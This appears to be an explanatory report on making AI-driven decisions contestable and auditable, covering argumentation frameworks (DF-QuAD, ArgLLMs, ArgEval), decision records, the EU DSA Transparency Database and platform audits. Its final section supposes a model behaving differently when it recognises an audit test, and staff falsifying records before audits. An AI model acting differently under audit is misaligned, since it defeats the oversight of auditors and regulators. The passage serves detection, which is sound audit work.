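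A widely used formula for the final strengths is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. It combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, $v_a$, and all its supporters into another, $v_s$, using the same rule for both:

$$F(v_1, \ldots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)$$

Attackers of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, combine to $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If there are no attackers, $v_a$ is 0. The formula then moves the argument's base score, $v_0$, down if the attack is stronger and up if the support is stronger:

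$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \geq v_s \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \end{cases}$$

Suppose "Suspend Ana" has a neutral base score of 0.5. Her shared address supports it with a strength of 0.8, and her long clean record attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The support is stronger by 0.2, so the decision has a strength of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. If the marketplace suspends everyone above 0.5, it suspends Ana. The 0.6 isn't a probability of fraud, so the marketplace can't compare it with her old fraud score or the 0.80 threshold.

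Ana replies that she moved into the flat after the banned seller had left, and sends her lease. This adds an attack of strength 0.9 on the argument about her address, whose strength falls to $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.08$. Her clean record is now stronger than that argument by 0.52, so the decision's strength falls to $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.52 = 0.24$, and she gets her account back.

Ana can also work out how strong her evidence has to be. The suspension ends once the address argument is no stronger than her clean record, and an attack of 0.25 is enough to weaken it that far. Even a reviewer who found the lease only mildly convincing would have to reinstate her.

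But somebody has to decide how much weight to give the lease. If sellers could set the number, fraudsters would choose 1.0. If the model sets it, Ana again depends on a judgement she can't inspect. A human reviewer seems the best choice, and would at least have to defend a specific number.

The choice of formula can also change the decision. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses DF-QuAD in its main experiments and quadratic energy in supplementary ones. Under quadratic energy, a single attack of strength $a$ divides an argument's score by $1 + a^2$. Suppose the reviewer scored Ana's lease at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the address argument would fall to 0.4 and Ana's suspension would be lifted. Under quadratic energy, it would fall only to 0.64, still stronger than her clean record, and she would stay suspended.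 The marketplace should therefore publish the formula with the rest of its policy.

### Argumentative language models

Freedman and colleagues call their system argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, and tested it on deciding whether claims are true:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or none if it can't find a convincing one. A deeper version also argues for and against each of those arguments.
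2. The same model rates how convincing each argument is, from 0% to 100%.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

A person can change a score, or add or remove an argument. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because an argument against it had a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, on the grounds that the argument was fallacious, produced the right verdict.

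Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument on one side never moves the result towards the other. Ordinary prompting offers no such guarantee, because an objection may have no effect on a model's answer or may change it unpredictably.

The proof does allow a challenge to have no effect, though. Suppose the model scored both Ana's shared address and her refunds at 1.0. Even if she completely disproved the address match, the refunds alone would keep the support at its maximum. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee. It adds the supporters together, so disproving the address match would change the result in this example.

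ArgLLMs can score a claim in two ways. In one, the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so only the arguments affect the result. In the other, the model also gives the claim a starting score. The table shows how often each method was right on sets of 500 claims, half of them true. Ranges cover the shallow and deep versions.

| Method | GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | GPT-4o mini, strategic reasoning | GPT-4o mini, medicine | GPT-4o, medicine |
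|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78% | 77% | 74% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 79% | 75% | 72% | 85% |
| Confidence score only | 79% | 74% | 71% | 82% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start | 74–78% | 66–67% | 62–65% | 74–76% |
| ArgLLM, model scores the claim | 81% | 74–75% | 71% | 80–83% |

GPT-4o was 9 to 11 percentage points less accurate on medical claims when its answers depended only on the arguments than when it was asked directly. Letting the model score the claim recovered most of the loss. But the model's confidence score was about as accurate without any arguments, so most of the recovered accuracy probably came from the score, which no argument explains.

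The starting score could change the outcome for Ana. If the reviewer scored her lease at 0.5, a neutral starting score would lead to a final score of 0.40 and end her suspension. If the model had started "Suspend Ana" at 0.9, the same arguments would lead to 0.72 and she would stay suspended. She could see the 0.9, but she couldn't learn from the framework where it came from.

### Corrections that apply to later cases

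A correction to an ArgLLM affects only one case. The next seller who moves into a banned seller's old flat has to find the same argument and win with it, much as each Robodebt recipient had to win separately at the tribunal. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) introduced a system called ArgEval, in which corrections can carry over to later cases. They tested it on recommending treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

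1. A language model reads the policy documents, in this case four clinical guidelines, and lists the possible decisions. The researchers kept nine common treatments from the 179 entries it found.
2. For each treatment, the model writes and scores general arguments for and against. It attaches a condition to each argument that a program can check, such as the patient having a low score for coping with daily life.
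3. When a patient's case arrives, a model extracts the relevant facts. A program deletes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD computes a strength for each treatment from those that remain.

People can contest the list of options, the arguments and their scores, the facts extracted about the person, and the definitions that determine which facts the model extracts. Correcting an extracted fact helps only that person, but changing a general argument affects every later case that meets its condition. For example, the marketplace could add a permanent attack on the shared-address argument for any seller who moved in after the banned account closed. The next seller in Ana's position would then benefit without having to think of the objection, if the file recorded when they moved in.

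Dejl and colleagues tried this by correcting the recommendations for one elderly patient. The system had rightly recommended a short course of radiotherapy but also rated a longer course and surgery too highly. The researchers adjusted the scores of arguments about the longer course. They also clarified two definitions, because the model hadn't inferred that the tumour's position ruled out surgery. Across 360 invented patients, the share of recommendations that matched an answer key reviewed by an oncologist rose from 80% to 88%.

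That is a large gain from one case, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the corrections themselves, knew the right answers, and deliberately chose a version of the system with room to improve. The 360 patients were every combination of a few characteristics, so many closely resembled the patient they had corrected. The measure was also lenient. A score of 0.45 counted as right both for an unsuitable treatment and for one that might be suitable, and one correction moved a score to just below 0.5. But the ranking of treatments also improved, so the gain didn't come only from scores crossing 0.5.

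These are the match rates before any corrections. Ranges cover different settings, and the ArgLLMs are a version that Dejl and colleagues adapted to choose between treatments:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 88% | 86% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start | 86–87% | 84–86% |
| ArgLLM, model scores the treatment | 84% | 82–84% |
| ArgEval, neutral start | 69–85% | 79–88% |
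| ArgEval, model scores the treatment | 44–69% | 63–77% |

When these newer models had the guidelines to read, letting the arguments alone decide lowered the ArgLLMs' performance by at most about 3 percentage points, and they did better with a neutral start than without one. The large loss in the earlier experiment may therefore have been partly due to the weakness of 2024 models, although the tasks and measures also differ.

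ArgEval's best version slightly outperformed ordinary prompting, and its worst was about half as accurate. An institution could find out which kind it had built only by testing it on cases with known answers. The range is probably so wide because a general argument affects every case it applies to. This is also why corrections last, but it means that a bad correction would spread as widely as a bad argument. If a fraudster persuaded one reviewer that shared addresses mean little, and the reviewer lowered the general score, every other fraudster would benefit. Reviewers should be free to correct facts about one seller, but a change to the general arguments needs approval from whoever sets the policy and a trial run on past cases.

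### Writing the norms in logic

Algocate, a system by the French researchers Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, relies more on rules that people have written in advance. It lets a person contest a decision by appealing to norms, such as a law or a lender's credit policy. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Henin and Le Métayer argue that explaining an algorithm isn't enough to make it legitimate, and that its decisions must also be justifiable and contestable.

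*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of justification with a loan. The lender refuses an applicant because her debts exceed 45% of her income, and cites the regulation behind the limit. She objects that she has just found a permanent job that pays more. The lender replies that it must hold everyone to the same limit.

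The lender's reply may miss her point. A higher income lowers the ratio, so she may be asking the lender to use the right income rather than to make an exception. A norm about which income counts would settle the matter, but Algocate can't apply one if the lender hasn't written it.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea of building on norms is sound but hard to put into practice, because Algocate needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of how strong the arguments are. For Ana's case, the marketplace would need rules such as:

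$$\text{address match} \land \lnot\,\text{moved in after the ban} \Rightarrow \text{grounds for suspension}$$

It would also have to decide in advance whether a genuine recall letter outranks a high number of refunds. Without a rule for recall letters, the system couldn't take Ana's into account.

In return, people choose the rules and their ranking, and can publish both before any case arises. This approach might suit a benefits agency whose statute sets fixed income limits, but it would be a poor fit for a ban on "abusive conduct". ArgEval is a compromise in which a model turns ordinary policy documents into conditions that a program can check. This saves people from writing everything in logic, but they have to check the model's translation.

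### What the formula leaves unexplained

Freedman et al. and Dejl et al. both describe their systems' explanations as faithful. This is true of the last step, where the decision is computed, because anyone with the arguments and scores can repeat the calculation. But a language model chose those arguments and scores, and the framework doesn't show why it chose them.

Suppose an ArgLLM scored Ana's clean record at 0.6 but would have scored the same record at 0.9 if she had a different surname. With 0.9, the decision score would have been 0.45 and she would have kept her account. Her surname determined the outcome, but it doesn't appear in any of the displayed arguments.

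The model can also change the outcome by leaving arguments out. An ArgLLM writes at most one supporting argument for each claim, so it would have to choose between Ana's address and her 14 refunds. If it had included both, with the refunds scored at 0.6, her successful challenge to the address would have lowered the decision's score only to 0.52, and she would have stayed suspended.

There is little evidence about how well models write and score arguments. Freedman and colleagues judged the models' scores by whether the final verdicts were right, but a system can reach the right verdict from bad arguments. They didn't compare the scores with people's, because they expected people to disagree about how strong an argument is. In a pilot, rewording the prompts could change accuracy considerably. They took GPT-4o's results as a sign that even powerful models may be fairly weak at writing and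 scoring arguments without further training.

The marketplace could look for such influences by rerunning the case with another surname and comparing each argument's score between the two runs. This could reveal more than comparing decisions, because it would show which argument the surname had affected, even if the decision stayed the same.

ArgEval has a better claim to faithfulness than ArgLLMs because its model writes and scores the arguments before it sees any case. Ana's surname couldn't have influenced the score for a shared address. It could still affect which facts the model extracts from her file, but Ana could compare a list of them with her own records. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking every argument to its source text, which would make such checks easier.

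A model would still pick the general scores. Because these scores apply to every seller, setting them is as much a policy decision as setting the old threshold was. The marketplace's staff should therefore decide how much a shared address counts and be ready to defend the number.

### Can ordinary people use these systems?

No one seems to have reported laypeople using any of these systems in a real dispute. Freedman and colleagues planned to test theirs with people, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web tool that lets anyone try the method, see the arguments and contest them. Trying a demonstration is very different from going through an appeal in which someone's income is at stake and the other side may resist.

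Vasileiou and colleagues note that current prototypes work only in constrained settings. They also ask how easily people can find and correct a mistake, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than making the decision without the system.

Ana would have to know which claim to use her evidence against, as well as what it proves. Suppose the reviewer scores her lease at 0.4. If she uses it against the argument about her address, the suspension's score falls to 0.44 and she gets her account back. If she uses it against the suspension directly, the score falls only to 0.52 and she stays suspended. Most sellers wouldn't know that this choice mattered, so somebody would have to make it for them, preferably someone who doesn't work for the fraud team.

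## Auditing an institution's reasons and appeals

Ana can check the facts in her own notice, but unlike an auditor with access to thousands of decisions, she can't find out how the marketplace treats other sellers or how many of them dropped a good case.

The auditor should begin with the decision records, which the marketplace keeps for later review, because nobody can rerun a case from a poor record. The next step is to rerun a sample of cases to test whether the stated reasons are true. The auditor can then check whether the notices are specific, which matters little if the reasons are false. Finally, the auditor should check whether appeals correct mistakes, because a marketplace could pass all the earlier checks and still employ reviewers who reject every appeal.

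### What a decision record needs

In *Record Sufficiency*, Amadeus Brandes sets two tests for a decision record. It must be true, and someone who sees nothing else except the documents it cites must be able to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. In Ana's case, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer for Ana's suspension |
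|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The marketplace's monitoring system flagged Ana's account as fraudulent. |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Honest sellers can also have many refunds and share an address with a banned seller. |
| What material did the decision rest on? | 14 refunds, the address match and her sales history |
| Who or what decided? | A language model. No employee looked at the case first. |
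| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Section 7 of the seller terms bans fraudulent listings. The model inferred fraud mainly from the address match. |
| What was the outcome, where and for how long? | Suspension in every country from 9 November 2026, with no end date |
| What does the outcome not establish? | That Ana broke the law, or that she knows the banned seller |
| What must stay true for the outcome to hold? | Her address in the file is correct, and the other seller's ban stands. |
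| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, but the model may answer differently in a few runs. |
| Where can she challenge it, and on what grounds? | She can complain to the marketplace until 9 May 2027 that a fact is wrong or has an innocent explanation. |

If the marketplace later found that it had banned the other seller by mistake, staff could use the eighth answer to find every suspension that depended on that ban.

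The ninth question takes more work when a language model decides. To repeat the decision, an auditor needs:

- the exact version of the model, because a supplier may put a new model behind the same name
- the full instructions, including any text that the marketplace adds automatically
- copies of the documents the model retrieved, because a link to a policy leads to today's policy
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words

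The auditor can use these to rerun the case. If the model suspends Ana in 28 of 30 runs, the recorded decision was typical. If it suspends her in only 3, either the marketplace acted on an unusual output or the record is incomplete.

Software can do only part of the checking. Brandes designed a data format for decision records, and it accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter automated checks rejected that record, but they passed one in which Brandes had changed a dissenting vote to agreement, as well as a truthful record of a wrong decision about a clinical trial. A careful reader could catch the wrong decision by comparing two dates in the record, but would need another source, such as the voting software's own log, to catch the falsified vote. Brandes invented all these records, so they don't show how often such problems occur. Still,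 an auditor would be wise to compare the marketplace's records with records from other sources, such as the model supplier's logs or a seller's own accounts.

### Choosing cases to rerun and notices to read

For the reruns, the auditor should choose cases at random and change the facts that each notice cites, as the marketplace did with Ana's refunds and address. Suppose the auditor tests 100 notices and finds no false reasons. As many as 3% of all the marketplace's notices could still be false, because a sample of 100 would then come out clean about one time in twenty:

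$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

At a marketplace that suspends 10,000 sellers a year, 3% would be 300 people with false reasons.

An auditor can test whether a notice is specific by asking, as Brandes did of real statements, whether the same words would be equally true of any decision of that type on the same ground. "Suspicious refund pattern" is not specific because it would fit every suspension over refunds, whereas "You issued 14 refunds between 10 October and 8 November" would fit very few.

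### The EU's database of reasons

Online platforms in the EU must send a copy of each statement of reasons (the notice required by Article 17 of the Digital Services Act), with personal data removed, to a public Transparency Database. The database opened in September 2023 and listed more than 4.7 billion statements by 16 November 2026.

Its form has 35 fields. Brandes found that they fully cover four of the ten questions: what material the platform considered, who or what decided, which rule applied and what the outcome was. The form partly covers what someone asserted and what the outcome doesn't establish. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the outcome depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision or how to challenge it. The last gap is less serious because platforms must explain how to challenge the decision in the notice they send to the person.

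Platforms often put little information in the existing fields. Brandes looked at 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and 18 of them had no explanation of why the item broke the rule. In one of the better statements, the platform said that a browser extension had asked for two named permissions it didn't use. Another platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small and comes mostly from one day, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

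Larger studies support the same conclusion. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, estimated that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. A platform can cite its terms and still say exactly what the user did, but Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found that platforms seldom use the optional fields for details.

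Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) found in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. TikTok may be stricter, have more posts that break its rules, or count actions differently. The database leaves out the posts, so outsiders can't tell which.

Comparing the database with other records can reveal inconsistencies. X's own transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions against users for breaking its terms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that X disclosed no use of automation in the database for the same period. At least one of the two accounts must be wrong or incomplete.

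The form's design may partly explain vague entries. Each statement needs one of 17 categories, such as scams or animal welfare. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, used GPT-4.1 to match these categories to 447 policy documents from 31 large services. The model assigned the catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", more often than any other, in 21.4% of its matches. But when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30% of the model's matches agreed with the researcher's, and only 12% did for the catch-all.

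The form itself provides better evidence, because its catch-all has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and goods that users may not sell, all of which overlap with other categories. A marketplace that suspends a seller for fraud could truthfully choose either "scams" or the catch-all, since fraud also breaks its terms. The number of fraud suspensions in the database would therefore depend partly on which label each marketplace prefers.

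Rules that don't concern harm, such as a requirement for sellers to verify their identity, have no category of their own. Ranucci and colleagues suggest adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule, adding options for each type of service, and making the optional details compulsory. Someone would still have to read the entries, because the platform that wrote "VIDE" did so in a compulsory field.

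### Why reversal rates mislead

Suppose the marketplace suspends 10,000 sellers in a year. Of these, 400 appeal, and reviewers reinstate 240, a reversal rate of 60%. That rate can't be applied to all suspensions, because the sellers who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't. Some of the other 9,600 suspensions may also have been wrong.

To find out about those, an auditor rechecks a random sample of 300 and finds 18 mistakes, or 6%. If the same share holds for all 9,600, about 576 sellers are still wrongly suspended. Another sample of 300 might have contained 12 mistakes or 25, so the auditor should report a range. A standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

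$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of mistakes in the sample (0.06), $n$ is the sample size (300), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 3.8% to 9.3%, or roughly 370 to 890 uncorrected mistakes.

The auditor can now estimate the share of mistakes that appeals correct. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the marketplace made about 816 mistakes, of which appeals corrected 240 (29%) and left 576 in place. Given the sampling uncertainty, the share is between about 21% and 39%. An institution that grants most appeals may therefore still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

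| Figure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of appeals succeeded | How often reviewers side with people who appeal | How many suspensions were wrong, or whether the reviewers were right |
| 6% of unappealed cases were wrong | Roughly how many mistakes nobody appealed | Which other sellers are affected, or mistakes that nobody could spot from the file |
| Appeals corrected about 29% of mistakes | How much protection appeals give sellers as a group | Whether sellers stayed silent because of poor notices, short deadlines or something else |

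Suppose that the next year the marketplace makes the same 816 mistakes and again receives 400 appeals, but tells its reviewers to be strict, and they reverse only 40 decisions. The reversal rate falls from 60% to 10%, and 776 honest sellers remain suspended. The marketplace could present the lower rate as evidence that its model had become more accurate.

The people rechecking the sample can also make errors. If they fault 2% of sound decisions, about 6 of the 18 mistakes they found aren't real, and the estimate falls from 576 to about 390. Having two people judge each case separately, without telling them what the model decided, would help reduce these errors.

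The figure of 576 may also be too low, because sellers who never appealed never sent their evidence. An auditor reading only the files would conclude that a seller who had a recall letter but never submitted it was a fraudster. The auditor should write to the sellers in the sample and ask whether they have anything to add.

A sample of 300 is also too small to compare groups of sellers. If it includes 30 sellers from one country and 3 of their suspensions were wrong, the true rate for that country could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The auditor would have to sample more sellers from that country to narrow the range. The auditor would also need to check the 400 appeals, since reviewers may have reinstated fraudsters or turned away honest sellers.

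### What yearly audits of large platforms have found

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. For each duty under the Act, the auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion, or declines to give one for lack of evidence.

Auditors mostly check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors reading documents, questioning managers, watching a procedure in action, seeking confirmation from third parties and sometimes repeating a procedure themselves. Accountants developed these methods for financial reporting and similar systems, which change less than AI systems do.

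The first audits, from 2024, found failures to give reasons. Booking.com had removed content without sending affected users a statement of reasons. YouTube had sent 14% of its statements to the Transparency Database later than its own four-day target. Zornetta reports that auditors found fault with the database submissions of five of the 17 platforms required to make them, and gave no verdict on two others. X's auditor passed its submissions even though 19,828 automated actions were missing from the database.

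KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. The table shows how often auditors gave a negative opinion:

| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who reported content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |
| Give reasons to people whose content or account the platform restricts | 26% | 5% |
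| Tell people the result of their complaint and their further options | 15% | 24% |
| Send statements of reasons to the database | 26% | 14% |

The fall from 26% to 5% looks like real progress on giving reasons, but part of it may be because the second round included more platforms and auditors declined to give an opinion on this duty in 14% of cases. KPMG also found that many statements of reasons still omitted the legal basis, the use of automation or the options for redress. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it isn't neutral.

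In the second round of DSA audits, 71% of platforms got a positive opinion on complaint handling. That is weak evidence that complaints correct mistakes, if auditors worked as they had in the first round. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that Facebook's auditor, Ernst & Young, let Facebook interpret unclear terms in the law. Facebook defined "timely" complaint handling as handling within 72 hours, a standard that a platform could meet by quickly rejecting every complaint. Holznagel also saw no sign that auditors had tested platforms on a large scale, for example by submitting many reports of illegal content and tracking the results.

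In its first audit of Facebook, Ernst & Young gave no opinion on some of the main duties, including the duty to give reasons and parts of the duty to handle complaints, because the European Commission was investigating them. The firm argued that the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Anyone who relied on the first audit would therefore have learned little about the duties that most worried the regulator.

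A third round of reports has just come out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets people search the audits with an AI assistant and provides page references to the originals. This should make it easier to check whether auditors are still skipping the same duties.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Audits of automated decisions made outside platforms can be even narrower. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

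*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that Groves and colleagues counted nineteen published audits in the first six months. That seems very few for a city of New York's size, but calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many employers use such tools. Employers may also have little to lose by ignoring the law. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) puts the penalty at \$500 for a first violation and more for later ones, so the first penalty could well be less than the price of an audit.

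The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of one group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool puts forward 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio can reveal unequal treatment, but a tool that wrongly rejected half the good candidates in every group could still have a ratio of 1. The ratio also doesn't show whether a rejected candidate received a true reason or could challenge the decision.

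*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect, or whether they should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analyse audits made under the law and discuss problems with how reliable the data is and which groups the audits include. They sell software for these audits, so they have an interest in the law's future, but also direct experience of its gaps.

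### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Large platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had failed to comply with nine duties. Unlike other auditors, FTI gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on managing risks to the public and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) recounts that BDO gave no opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty that year, although the overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

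X may have fixed some of the problems that FTI found, but a company that can replace a critical auditor gives every other auditor a reason to soften its criticism.

Solarova and colleagues mention three alternatives: rotating audit firms, public funding, and adversarial audits, in which the auditor doesn't work for the company. They say people have largely overlooked all three, and there is little evidence yet of how any would work for platforms. Rotation looks the weakest, because the Act already limits long relationships between auditors and platforms, and X changed its auditor without being told to. It would help more if a regulator picked the auditor and collected the fee from the platform.

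It should be easier to stop auditors from skipping duties that are under investigation. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits this, and FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can examine such duties and find faults.

### When the auditor can't examine the model that decided

Article 37 entitles auditors to all relevant data, but they don't always make much use of it. In its audit of YouTube, Ernst & Young gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the company's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. Poor documentation can also make access useless. LinkedIn's auditors couldn't verify its transparency report because the company had no list of the systems and steps that produced the figures.

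Access to internal data helps when auditors use it. Zalando's auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published.

Outsiders without access to a platform's systems can still check some of its stated reasons by creating accounts and controlling what those accounts do. In one test that Solarova and colleagues cite, researchers used TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment, and TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos". A marketplace's suspensions of sellers would be harder to test this way, since a fake seller would need fake customers and refunds. To test suspensions, the marketplace would have to let an auditor run its model on edited copies of real files.

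An AI model may have changed by the time its decisions are audited. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) covers the year from August 2023 to August 2024, and platforms published their first audits at the end of 2024. If a platform had replaced a model in September 2023, the public would have waited more than a year to read about the old model's decisions. An institution should therefore keep each version of a model until the appeals and audits that concern it are over, and its contract with the supplier should guarantee this. If the supplier has already withdrawn a model, the auditor should treat the reasons that model gave as unverified, since testing the replacement can't confirm them.

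The auditor could also run a fixed set of cases every few weeks. When researchers repeatedly asked language models to reproduce Wikipedia pages, they noticed changes within two weeks that a yearly audit could easily have missed.

A system may also behave differently during an audit, because staff have prepared for it or because the model recognises a test. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described coworkers falsifying records. In one account, records were changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards.

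The usual remedy is to test without warning and make the test cases look like real ones. This is feasible for some decisions. Holznagel notes that under an earlier German law on illegal posts, testers sent platforms many reports and watched how the platforms responded. An auditor who suspects that the marketplace's model responds differently to tests can also submit copies of old cases. If the model normally gives the same answer on 95% of reruns but matches the recorded decisions on only 80% of the copies, either the model has changed, the records are wrong, or the model is responding differently to the test. The auditor shouldn't rely on the other results until the marketplace has explained the gap.
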